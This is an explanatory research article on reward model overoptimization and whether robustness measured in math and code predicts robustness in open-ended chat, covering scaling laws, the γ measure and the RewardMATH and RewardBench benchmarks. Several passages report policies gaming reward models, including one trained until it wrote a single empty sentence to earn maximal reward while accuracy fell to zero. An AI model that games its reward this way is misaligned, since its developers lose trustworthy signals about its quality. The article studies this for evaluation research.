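# Whether reward model robustness in math and code predicts robustness in open-ended chat

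## Reward models, exploitation and three meanings of "predicts"

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a request and a candidate answer and returns a single number estimating how good the answer is. AI developers use reward models to train large language models and to select among their answers, because paying people to grade every answer would cost too much. The policy is the language model whose answers the reward model scores.

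A reward model's score only approximates the quality of an answer, so a policy can exploit the model's errors to gain reward without giving better answers. A reward model is robust to the extent that its scores keep tracking true quality as the policy is trained harder to raise them. Researchers often measure robustness in mathematics and programming, where a program can mark an answer right or wrong. Much of what people ask language models for, such as advice, explanations and drafts, has many acceptable answers and no program that can grade them. Whether a math result is evidence about robustness in this kind of open-ended chat depends on which conclusion one hopes to transfer.

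Most reward models learn from comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then train a model to predict those choices. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, give it for a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, with r as the score:

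P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Suppose one answer scores 2.0 and the other 1.0. The exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum is 0.73, so the model predicts that the first answer wins 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, since only the gap matters. In training, the loss for each comparison is log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first answer and 1.31 if the annotator chose the second. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss.

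The formula does not include the reason for a choice, so if annotators tend to pick longer answers, length earns reward. The choices are also noisy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put the usual rate of agreement between annotators at 60 to 75% in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

### Two ways of optimizing against a score

In best-of-n sampling, or reranking, the policy writes n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The policy itself stays as it was. In reinforcement learning the policy changes: a training algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts its weights in small steps so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the initial policy. For a question q and an answer a, Coste and colleagues write the penalized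 reward as

R(q, a) − β log [π(a|q) / π_init(a|q)]

where π and π_init are the probabilities that the current and the initial policy assign to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of that logarithm over the current policy's answers is the KL divergence, the standard measure of how far optimization has moved the distribution of answers from where it started. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

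For best-of-n sampling there is a convenient formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The percentile u of a single draw under the reward model is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The percentile of the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that density, taken over the best draw, is the expression above. It comes to about 1.8 nats for n = 16, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,024. Each further nat of pressure multiplies the number of samples needed by roughly e.

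*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. Its counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each individual answer is very improbable relative to the number of samples, which is plausible for a page of prose or a worked solution. It can greatly overstate the divergence for one-word replies, so using the same n in two settings does not guarantee the same pressure.

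### The overoptimization curve

Most later work on the subject starts from a curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured on models of the GPT-3 generation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more preference labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

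The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off and then fell. Overoptimization begins at the point after which reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning d(α − β log d). In both, α governs the early gain and β (a different β from the penalty weight above) governs how fast the proxy's errors eat into it. For best-of-n, a little algebra puts the peak at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 samples per prompt, and returns to its starting level at 16 nats, which would take some 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then held in a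 run up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, meaning a later and gentler decline.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true quality to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model can learn that longer is better everywhere, and optimization will push the policy to lengths where that is false. Ordinary noise alone would not explain why quality falls rather than levelling off. If the proxy score equals true quality plus well-behaved independent noise, choosing high scores partly means choosing lucky noise, but quality still rises, though by less than the score suggests.

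They also found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a comparable effect, and warned against using KL to compare the two methods. A math study that uses best-of-n and a chat study that uses PPO therefore have no common scale for optimization pressure, even when both report KL in nats.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar declines under direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It adds that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

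In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL budget. Raising K well past log M therefore adds no gain and risks a decline. They tested how the gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the rule fit closely. If the rule holds, doubling the data justifies about a doubling of n. It also suggests that a reward model trained on many math comparisons and few chat comparisons could tolerate quite different amounts of optimization in the two settings.

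### Why researchers turned to math and code

Both of these scaling studies use a reward model as the gold standard. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation because reward models correlate with one another, so the synthetic result might not hold for human judgments. If the gold and proxy models both overrate long answers, the gold score keeps rising with length and the experiment does not detect the exploitation.

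Human judges would avoid that particular problem, but there are too many answers for them to score. In their largest best-of-n runs, Coste and colleagues scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 12.5 million in total. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the gold-standard approach as running the whole training process and then testing the finished language model, but they consider this prohibitively expensive. A less expensive substitute is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. However, according to *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of differing quality, and accuracy alone may not fully reflect overoptimization.

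A math problem with a known answer, or a coding exercise with a set of tests, avoids both the cost and the shared errors. A program can mark half a million answers for almost nothing, and a checker that compares final numbers doesn't share the reward model's biases about length or tone. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, had a further reason for choosing math. People agree that a correct answer is better than an incorrect one, but they disagree about what makes a good chat answer, so a reward model might do poorly on chat because there is no consensus to learn. The team ran 14 reward models on 500 problems with 1,024 answers to each, and condensed each reward model's curves into one number, the degree of overoptimization γ.

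A checker sometimes exposes a very large gap between a policy's reward and its accuracy. *Reward Under Attack* trained a policy on the scores of a reward model that grades mathematical reasoning step by step. The policy earned nearly perfect scores but got under 4% of the math right. Much of that failure could have gone unnoticed if the policy had been judged by a second reward model with the same weaknesses.

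### What "predicts" can mean

The features that make math convenient also set it apart from conversation, which raises a problem of external validity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines external validity as the extent to which evaluation results can serve as a proxy for a model's behavior outside the evaluation environment. Internal validity concerns only whether the result is true within that environment. A math experiment can therefore be internally valid and still provide little evidence about chat.

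The social science paper *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) divides external validity into populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. In a reward model experiment, the population is the prompts and answers, and the treatment is the reward model or the fix under test. The outcome is quality by the gold standard, and the context includes the policy, the optimization method and the pressure. Going from math to chat changes both the population and the outcome, and it also changes the context unless the experimenters take care to hold it fixed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), written for trials of AI with human participants, gives advice that also suits reward model studies. It recommends that each study specify the population, task and setting for which its findings should hold, and the extra evidence needed to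 generalize further.

A benchmark can be a good guide to which model is better even when it is a poor guide to absolute performance. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, with new pictures collected in the same way. Models did 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their order. This is only somewhat encouraging for reward models, because both versions of ImageNet tested the same task, labeling pictures, while a correct integral and a helpful reply to a worried parent have much less in common.

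Someone who says that robustness in math predicts robustness in chat may be making any of three claims.

One meaning is a ranking claim: reward models that rank as robust in math also rank as robust in chat. A developer relies on this claim when choosing an off-the-shelf reward model for a chatbot by its math results. A proper test would train the same policies against the same reward models, at matched optimization pressure in both settings, and compare the two rankings. It would require a checker in math and an equally trustworthy measure in chat, such as human votes on the trained chat models. No published study appears to have done all of this. The test would also require a fair number of reward models, because with 14, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.54 to be significant at the conventional 5% level.

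The ordering must also be reasonably stable within each setting, and it may not be. Malik and colleagues found that the best reward model for reinforcement learning depends on the training setup, and that results can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different model lineages. If changing the policy changes the ordering within math, a weak correlation between math and chat is hard to interpret.

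The method claim is that a method that reduces exploitation in math also reduces it in chat. Coste and colleagues tested ensembles as one way to reduce exploitation. They trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points, and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. On general instructions, with a synthetic gold standard, both versions practically eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n sampling. To test whether a fix carries over, one would run math and chat each with and without it and compare the reductions in exploitation. The fix can carry over even if the reward models rank differently in the two settings, as long as it acts on a kind of error that both share. Taking the lowest score helps when at least one of the five reward models does not overrate the answer, but it can't help when all five have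 learned the same bias from the same annotators.

The test-design claim is that a benchmark design that works in math also works in chat. Testing it would require building a new benchmark from chat prompts with the same design, then checking whether its scores forecast what happens when a policy is optimized against each reward model in chat. This claim can hold even if the ranking claim is false, because math and chat benchmarks with the same design may rank different reward models highest and each be accurate in its own domain.

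Kim and colleagues argue for a version of the test-design claim. In math, they found that tests tracked overoptimization better when they compared several correct answers with several incorrect ones, drawn from many language models, than when they used single pairs. They then built similar tests for code and safety, and concluded that their findings generalize beyond math. The code result is firmer, but code, like math, is a checkable task. In safety, a language model judged whether the policy had refused or complied, a much narrower question than conversation quality. The linear fit between safety test scores and outcomes was not significant, although the rank correlation was above 0.6. Both extensions used nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling, which applies about 1.8 nats of optimization pressure, compared with 5.9 nats in the math experiments.

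## How exploitation is measured when answers can be checked

When a program can check every answer, researchers can measure exploitation by letting a reward model choose from more and more answers and counting how many of its choices are right. Kim and colleagues did this for 14 openly available reward models. Their published figures show what a robustness score in math measures and how well it generalizes to other math problems, optimization methods and test formats.

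### The reranking test

The problems came from MATH500, a standard set of 500 high-school-level math problems. The two policies were MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a math specialist, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. Each wrote 1,024 answers to every problem. Nine of the reward models score an answer as a whole. The other five are process reward models, which score each step of a solution. For these, the team took the geometric mean of the step scores so that a solution would not lose points just for having more steps.

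The team applied best-of-n sampling and measured the quality of the chosen answers by checking whether they were correct and by scoring them with a gold reward model. As the gold model, they used the one of the 14 reward models that chose the most correct answers at n = 64, a Skywork process reward model. Increasing n gives a curve of quality against x, the square root of the KL divergence, to which the team fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, x(α − βx). This requires each reward model to score 512,000 answers per policy.

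The formula for the degree of overoptimization is:

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx ÷ ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

Here f is the curve for the gold standard, g is the curve for the reward model under test, and k is the largest x reached, about 2.4 for 1,024 samples.

This description doesn't make clear what g plots. It could be the reward model's own score, which keeps climbing while true quality levels off. With a gold curve of x(0.4 − 0.1x) and a proxy curve of 0.4x, the area between the curves up to x = 2.4 is 0.46 and the area under the gold curve is 0.69, so γ ≈ 0.67. The paper's appendix suggests instead that both curves plot true quality, f for the answers the gold standard would choose and g for the answers the reward model chooses. If perfect choice gives 0.4x and the reward model's choices give x(0.4 − 0.1x), the area between the curves is still 0.46, but the area under f is 1.15, so γ is 0.40. The published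 values fit this reading better. Measured by accuracy, they range from 0.35 to 1.02 and fall almost linearly as the reward model's choices become more accurate.

On that reading, γ is the share of the available improvement that a reward model fails to achieve. It is 0 when the model chooses as well as the checker and 1 when it chooses no better than at random.

That makes γ a broader measure than its name suggests. A reward model that scored answers at random would have a γ of about 1 without causing any overoptimization, because the quality of its choices would stay flat instead of rising and then falling. A high γ can therefore come from exploitable errors or from an inability to judge math. A reward model that overrates long or fluent answers in math might well overrate them in chat too, but there is no obvious reason why one that can't follow algebra should be easy to exploit in conversation.

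Kim and colleagues report that γ correlates strongly with accuracy under best-of-64 sampling. On MATH500 the two measures are nearly the same quantity, because both are computed from the answers that the same reward model chooses for the same problems. For the math-specialist policy, the published figures give an r² of 0.99, meaning that a straight-line fit to one measure accounts for 99% of the variation in the other. A better test is Gaokao-math, a set of 390 translated problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, where r² is still about 0.89. So γ carries over well to new math problems, at least with the same policy and optimization method.

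### Sixteen cheaper tests

Few developers will score half a million answers to evaluate one reward model, so the team looked for a small test that would rank reward models in the same order. They tried 16 designs, varying who wrote the correct and incorrect answers, how many of each there were, and how to score the result. Under the strict rule, a reward model passes a problem only if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one. The lenient rule gives the share of correct–incorrect pairs that the model orders correctly. With three correct and three incorrect answers there are nine pairs, and a reward model that orders eight of them correctly scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.89 under the lenient one.

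The table shows how well eight of the designs track γ, measured by accuracy.

| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Scoring | r² with γ, math-specialist policy | r² with γ, Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, human-written | 1, from GPT-4 before preference training | single pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1, human-written | 1, from varied models | single pair | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from GPT-4 before preference training | single pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
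| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from varied models | single pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 3 restyled versions of one GPT-4o answer | 3 restyled versions of one GPT-4o answer | lenient | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from varied models | strict | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3, from varied models | 3, from varied models | lenient | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 3, from varied models | 3, from varied models | strict | 0.94 | 0.84 |

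The design in the top row is the one used by the math part of RewardBench, the widely used predecessor of RewardBench 2. Its scores say almost nothing about γ. Human solutions skip steps and average 219 tokens (word fragments), while machine-written ones average 407, so a reward model can do very well by giving short answers higher scores, whether or not they are correct. It can also do very badly for the opposite reason. The results for six of the reward models, with the math-specialist policy, show both:

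| Reward model | RewardBench-style pairs, % | γ | Best-of-64 accuracy, % | Accuracy after PPO, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1 PRM 7B | 79.9 | 0.42 | 56.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM 7B | 66.4 | 0.46 | 52.8 | 30.2 |
| InternLM2 7B | 94.9 | 0.60 | 46.0 | 29.4 |
| ReasonEval 7B | 14.8 | 0.77 | 37.0 | not run |
| ArmoRM 8B | 98.7 | 0.78 | 37.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenAssistant Pythia 1.4B | 95.1 | 0.99 | 26.2 | 26.0 |

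The OpenAssistant model scored 95.1% on the RewardBench-style pairs. When GPT-4o rewrites replaced the human solutions and the incorrect answers stayed the same, it scored 20.2%, far worse than guessing. ReasonEval scored only 14.8% on the original pairs, yet best-of-64 sampling yielded many more correct answers with ReasonEval than with the OpenAssistant model.

Removing the length gap helps a lot, but a test with a single pair can still miss rare errors that matter under best-of-n sampling, where one badly overrated wrong answer can be enough to get a wrong answer selected. Suppose a reward model overrates 5% of wrong answers so much that they beat a correct one. It will pass 95% of single-pair tests, but it will rank a correct answer above 20 independent wrong ones only 36% of the time. Comparing a correct answer with several wrong ones is therefore more likely to expose these errors.

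The result of a single-pair test also depends on which model writes the wrong answer. With GPT-4o rewrites as the correct answers, r² ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 across four models that supplied the wrong ones. Drawing the wrong answers at random from a pool of models raised r² to 0.82, and a second random draw gave the same figure. Restyling one wrong answer three ways, as RM-Bench does, adds less than using different wrong answers, because all three versions contain the same mistake. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that, with a fixed budget, adding answers per prompt improved a test more than adding prompts.

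The ordering at the top of the table is much less certain than the gap between top and bottom. With 14 reward models, a 95% confidence interval around an r² of 0.94 runs from roughly 0.83 to 0.98, which includes the values for several other designs. The tests also use the same MATH500 problems as γ. The Llama column adds less confirmation than it might seem to. For 12 of the 13 reward models other than the gold one, the accuracy-based and gold-model values of γ differ by the same factor, which two separate measurements would not normally produce.

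### The same reward models under reinforcement learning

Kim and colleagues also used PPO to train the math-specialist policy against ten of the reward models. γ still predicted the results, with an r² of about 0.75. But the design that tracked γ most closely, three against three with strict scoring, predicted accuracy after PPO less well (r² = 0.74) than the lenient version of the same test (r² = 0.83).

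The paper compares this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and advises benchmark designers to monitor γ without trying to match it perfectly. It also offers a more concrete explanation, which is that best-of-n sampling depends only on which answer scores highest, while PPO learns from the scores of all the answers the policy writes. A metric that gives partial credit for a partly correct ordering may therefore be a better guide to PPO's results.

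This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The ten trained policies scored between 26.0% and 30.2%, while best-of-64 accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 56.2%. With 500 problems, each PPO score has a standard error of about 2 points. For the Llama policy, the published scores for nine reward models give an r² of 0.78 with strict scoring and 0.82 with lenient scoring, a small difference in the same direction.

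Ranking tests also don't measure reward variance, which is how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the answers a policy is likely to write. This matters for reinforcement learning because policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from differences in score. If likely answers all get nearly the same score, learning is slow, even when the order is perfect. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum tenfold. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that trains one policy quickly may train another slowly.

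Strict and lenient scoring both ignore the size of the gaps, so reward variance can't by itself explain why one did better than the other. But it does make PPO results harder to interpret, because a policy may end up with low accuracy from learning slowly, without exploiting anything. Malik and colleagues saw mismatched reward models lag under PPO even though the same models had done well under best-of-n sampling.

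The Qwen process reward model has one of the two lowest γ values of the 14, and the policy trained against it did best in Kim and colleagues' PPO runs. *Reward Under Attack* reports a more alarming result for the same reward model. When a smaller policy was trained on its scores, using problems from the AIME 2024 competition, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to write a single introductory sentence with no math in it.

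Accuracy had little room to fall, because AIME problems are very hard for a policy of that size, and the two experiments also used different training algorithms. The case still shows a limit of the reranking test. A policy that normally tries to solve the problem will almost never reply with one empty sentence, so even 1,024 samples may not include such a reply for the reward model to score. Reinforcement learning can make a rare reply common. A low γ is therefore much weaker evidence about the answers a policy could learn to write than about those the starting policy already writes.

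### RewardMATH and the 95% scores

Before γ was introduced, Kim, Kang and colleagues used the one-against-nine design to build RewardMATH, a benchmark meant to fix the problems with RewardBench's math section (*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, 2024). Besides the length gap, they cited recent findings that about 20% of the annotations in the underlying dataset are wrong.

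RewardMATH has 483 problems, according to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which reuses it. Each problem comes with nine incorrect solutions and one correct solution, which is GPT-4's rewrite of a human solution. The incorrect solutions came from 14 models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), which also uses the benchmark. A reward model gets credit for a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine incorrect ones. Since this is strict, the benchmark also reports the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1/2 for a correct solution ranked second and 1/3 for one ranked third.

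The change reordered the reward models. The OpenAssistant model, among the best on RewardBench, scored 7.0%, while Beaver, the lowest-ranked whole-answer reward model there, scored 7.2%. These scores are practically equal, and both are below the 10% expected from guessing. In the same team's best-of-n experiments, overoptimization also set in quickly with the OpenAssistant model, and the collapse was smaller with reward models that had higher RewardMATH scores.

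*AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of math models from Nvidia, compares reward models' scores on the two benchmarks. Several models that scored around 95% or more on RewardBench's math split scored between 20% and 37% on RewardMATH. ArmoRM dropped from 98.7% to 20.5%, and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward from 96.9% to 22.2%. Liu and colleagues copied these RewardMATH figures from the benchmark's own paper, so they are not an independent measurement.

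Part of the fall comes from the scoring, since guessing earns 50% when there are two answers and 10% when there are ten. But the scoring can't account for all of it. If ArmoRM got only 1.3% of comparisons wrong, then with nine comparisons per problem it would fail on at most 11.7% of problems and score at least 88%. In the 2025 experiments, changing the answers while still using single pairs lowered ArmoRM's score by 31 points, from 98.7% on the RewardBench-style pairs to 67.5% on pairs with a GPT-4o rewrite and an incorrect answer from varied models. Raising the number of incorrect answers to nine lowered it further, to 20.5%.

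Some reward models' scores fell much less. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and AceMath-72B-RM scored above 95% on RewardBench and about 69% on RewardMATH. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training on varied machine-written solutions. Size may also have helped, although their 7-billion-parameter model still scored 58%. The Skywork process reward model scored only 78.5% on RewardBench but 51.3% on RewardMATH, higher than all the models that had fallen to between 20 and 37%.

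Liu and colleagues also ran a reranking test on seven sets of math and science problems, choosing one answer from eight each time. The most common final answer, chosen without a reward model, was right 65.0% of the time. The answers chosen using InternLM2 7B were right 62.5% of the time, and those chosen using the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward 62.3%, although both models have high RewardBench scores. Automatic checkers make some errors, for instance over equivalent ways of writing a number, but a program marked the answers from all three methods in the same way.

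Robustness scores can thus fail to transfer within math, even between two benchmarks built on the same problems. A high score on RewardBench's math split is poor evidence even about other math tests. The claim that math results predict chat results is too vague to test until it specifies which math score.

### The extension to code and safety

Kim and colleagues' code and safety tests each had three correct and three incorrect answers per prompt and used lenient scoring. Five language models wrote the code answers, and nine wrote the safety answers. The team sorted the code answers into correct and incorrect by running them against tests. GPT-4o-mini graded the safety answers on a four-point scale, which the team split in the middle to separate correct from incorrect.

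The team then compared the test scores with the Llama policy's best-of-16 results on a separate set of prompts. On code, the new test predicted these results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. On safety, RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the results, so choosing a reward model by its RM-Bench score would have tended to select a worse one. The new test's rank correlation of more than 0.6 was based on only 200 prompts, and with nine reward models a value below about 0.70 is not significant at the 5% level.

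Neither extension measured γ. Each examined whether a test predicts the quality of the chosen answers at a single level of optimization, n = 16, so neither could detect a decline in quality at higher levels. More importantly for transfer, the code test predicted code results and the safety test predicted safety results. Kim and colleagues did not report whether the reward models that did best in math also did best in code or safety, although the math experiment used the same nine models. The extensions therefore support the test-design claim, more for code than for safety, and leave the ranking claim untested.

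*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* did not test open-ended chat. Its RewardMATH project page calls extending the design to other reward model tasks a crucial next step, and notes that many wrong answers are easier to collect in math. A chat version would have to rely on human judgments, and strict scoring is especially sensitive to disagreement among them. If each of nine comparisons had an independent 25% chance of being mislabeled, even a perfect reward model would pass all nine only 7.5% of the time.

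## How the structure of answers changes exploitation

Conversation differs from math in several ways besides disagreement among judges, and each difference changes how a reward model's errors affect quality once a policy is optimized against them. Most math problems have a single correct answer that mathematicians agree on, and length and tone don't affect whether a final answer is right. In chat, one answer can be slightly better than another. A request for a wedding toast has thousands of acceptable answers, and guests disagree about which is best. Readers of a chat answer also care about its length and tone, up to a point.

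### Features that are good up to a point

Suppose a chat answer of length L, in arbitrary units, has a true value of L − L²/4 and receives a reward of L. Its value peaks at 1 when L = 2, drops to 0.75 at L = 3 and reaches 0 at L = 4, while the reward keeps rising. The reward model would have a pairwise accuracy of 100% on a benchmark of answers shorter than 2, even though it orders every pair of answers between 2 and 4 wrongly.

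The damage depends on the policy's initial answer lengths and the amount of optimization. If the lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5, most answers are too short, and some extra length helps. The average value of the chosen answer is 0.38 with one sample, 0.88 with best-of-16, 0.86 with best-of-64 and 0.13 with best-of-1,024. A test that stopped at best-of-16, as Kim and colleagues' code and safety tests did, would show this reward model more than doubling the quality of the answers.

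In math, the same reward model produces a different curve. If length is unrelated to correctness, choosing the longest solution is no better than choosing at random, so accuracy stays flat and γ is about 1.

A reward model can also look perfect in math and still have this flaw. Suppose its score is L, plus 10 points for a correct final answer. On a math problem, it will almost always choose a correct solution if there is one, so its γ is 0. It chooses the longest correct solution, but the checker marks all correct solutions as equally right. On a chat request where none of the answers contains a mistake, only L separates them, and the reward model lowers quality just as before. A good math score therefore doesn't limit how strongly a reward model can favor features that the checker ignores.

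How much length people want is hard to determine. In human votes, an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival wins 13.9 percentage points more often, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), and reward models can learn to favor length too. Some of that preference may be justified. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs deliberately built to differ in quality, and the longer output was the better one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Even after regenerating outputs to reverse which was longer, the researchers could not separate length bias from substance, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis.

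A study of AI tutoring, *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), points the other way. Each additional 100 words in a tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding. The study did not vary length experimentally, and more confused students may get longer replies. Still, the point at which extra length stops helping probably differs between kinds of request, so it is hard to tell how much of a reward model's preference for length is an error. In math, any credit for length is an error if the aim is to find correct answers.

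### Many acceptable answers

Exploitation also depends on how often the policy comes across an answer that the reward model overrates. Suppose some stock phrase earns a very high score whatever else the answer contains, and that it appears in 1 of 100 chat samples but only 1 of 10,000 math samples. If p is the phrase's frequency, the chance of meeting it at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

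With n = 64, the chance that at least one sample contains the phrase is 47% in chat and 0.6% in math. In a test of 500 math problems, the phrase would appear in about three, so it could lower accuracy by at most 0.6 points, well within the test's standard error of roughly 2 points. The test therefore barely measures vulnerability to this exploit. Raising n to 1,024 increases the chance in math to 10%, and matching the 47% in chat would take about 6,400 samples per problem.

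These frequencies are invented, and for some exploits the order could be reversed. Language models produce much less variety than open-ended requests allow, so the wide range of acceptable answers in chat may not give a policy more chances to find exploits. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most fell into two clusters, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver." A best-of-n test in chat may therefore examine only a small part of the range of acceptable answers, even when n is large.

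Having many acceptable answers also makes a new kind of error possible, in which a reward model gives dissimilar scores to equally good answers. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 tests for this directly. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The correlation was weaker among answers of similar quality, and also among the answers on which raters disagreed most. Some of the first drop is automatic, since correlations shrink when quality varies less. But optimization still acts on any remaining differences in score. If the answers really are equally good, the policy loses variety but not quality, and a gold standard that grades one answer at a time will not detect the loss.

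In one training experiment, the choice of reward mattered more where answers had more room to vary. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 competition math problems, once with a checker supplying the reward and once with a reward model that never saw the correct answers. Accuracy on MATH500 was 79.8% with the checker and 78.8% with the reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that adjusts for length, the model trained with the reward model won 34.3% of comparisons and the one trained with the checker won 29.9%. The team repeated the experiment with questions from the web, which cover more subjects and leave more room for explanation. Math scores again differed by no more than 1.5 points, but the chat win rate was 12.7 points higher with the reward model.

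Yin and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward affects chat quality mainly when prompts allow answers to differ in more than the final result. By the same reasoning, training on math problems may leave most of a reward model's preferences, good or bad, unused. The experiment measured gains, not exploitation, and language models judged the chat answers. It does show that a policy can train on math with a reward model without an obvious collapse, even with no penalty for moving away from the initial policy. That is weak evidence about what would happen with the same reward model on prompts that allow more varied answers.

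### Disagreement and crowd preference

The best argument for testing in math, which Kim and colleagues gave for choosing it, is that it removes disagreement among people. Any mismatch between a reward model's test scores and the policy it produces must then come from the reward model or the test.

If two reward models pick the better answer 90% and 80% of the time, and human labels are wrong at random in a quarter of comparisons, the measured accuracies are 70% and 65%. This halves the gap, so telling the two models apart takes about seven times as many comparisons. If disagreement is only noise, a chat test can overcome it by collecting more labels, and the advantage of math is mainly that it needs fewer of them.

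Some disagreement reflects real differences in taste, however. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), at least 7% of participants asked an AI system for a shorter response at some point, and at least 24% asked for a longer one. Suppose that half of all users get the most value from answers of length 1 and half from answers of length 3, with value falling away on both sides as in the earlier example. The best single length is still 2, but everyone now gets a value of 0.75 instead of 1. A reward model without information about the user can't do better, even with more labels. A chat test that used 1 as the standard would wrongly count this shortfall as reward model error. The argument is right that removing disagreement isolates the reward model's own errors.

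The errors a math test isolates may not be the ones that matter in chat. Random disagreement among annotators tends to average out when developers train a reward model on many comparisons, but a bias that most annotators share does not. A checker exposes such a bias only when the bias leads the reward model to choose a wrong answer.

On hard questions, crowd workers can prefer wrong answers to correct ones. In *JudgeBench*, a benchmark for AI judges, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) rank three standards: an answer should first follow the instructions, then be correct, and only then suit people's taste in style. They argue that crowd workers short of time will often reverse the last two, choosing a wrong answer because it is longer or sounds more plausible. They base this on the difficulty of the questions, not on a count of crowd votes. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) measured something similar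 in medicine and found that answers with higher preference scores tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria, and that the winning answers were systematically longer.

To build JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions that had at least one correct and one incorrect answer. They used a program to check the answers and a second language model to remove cases where an answer was marked wrong only because of its formatting. This produced 350 pairs of answers: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on code. Because the same model wrote both answers in each pair, differences in style are little help in telling which one is correct.

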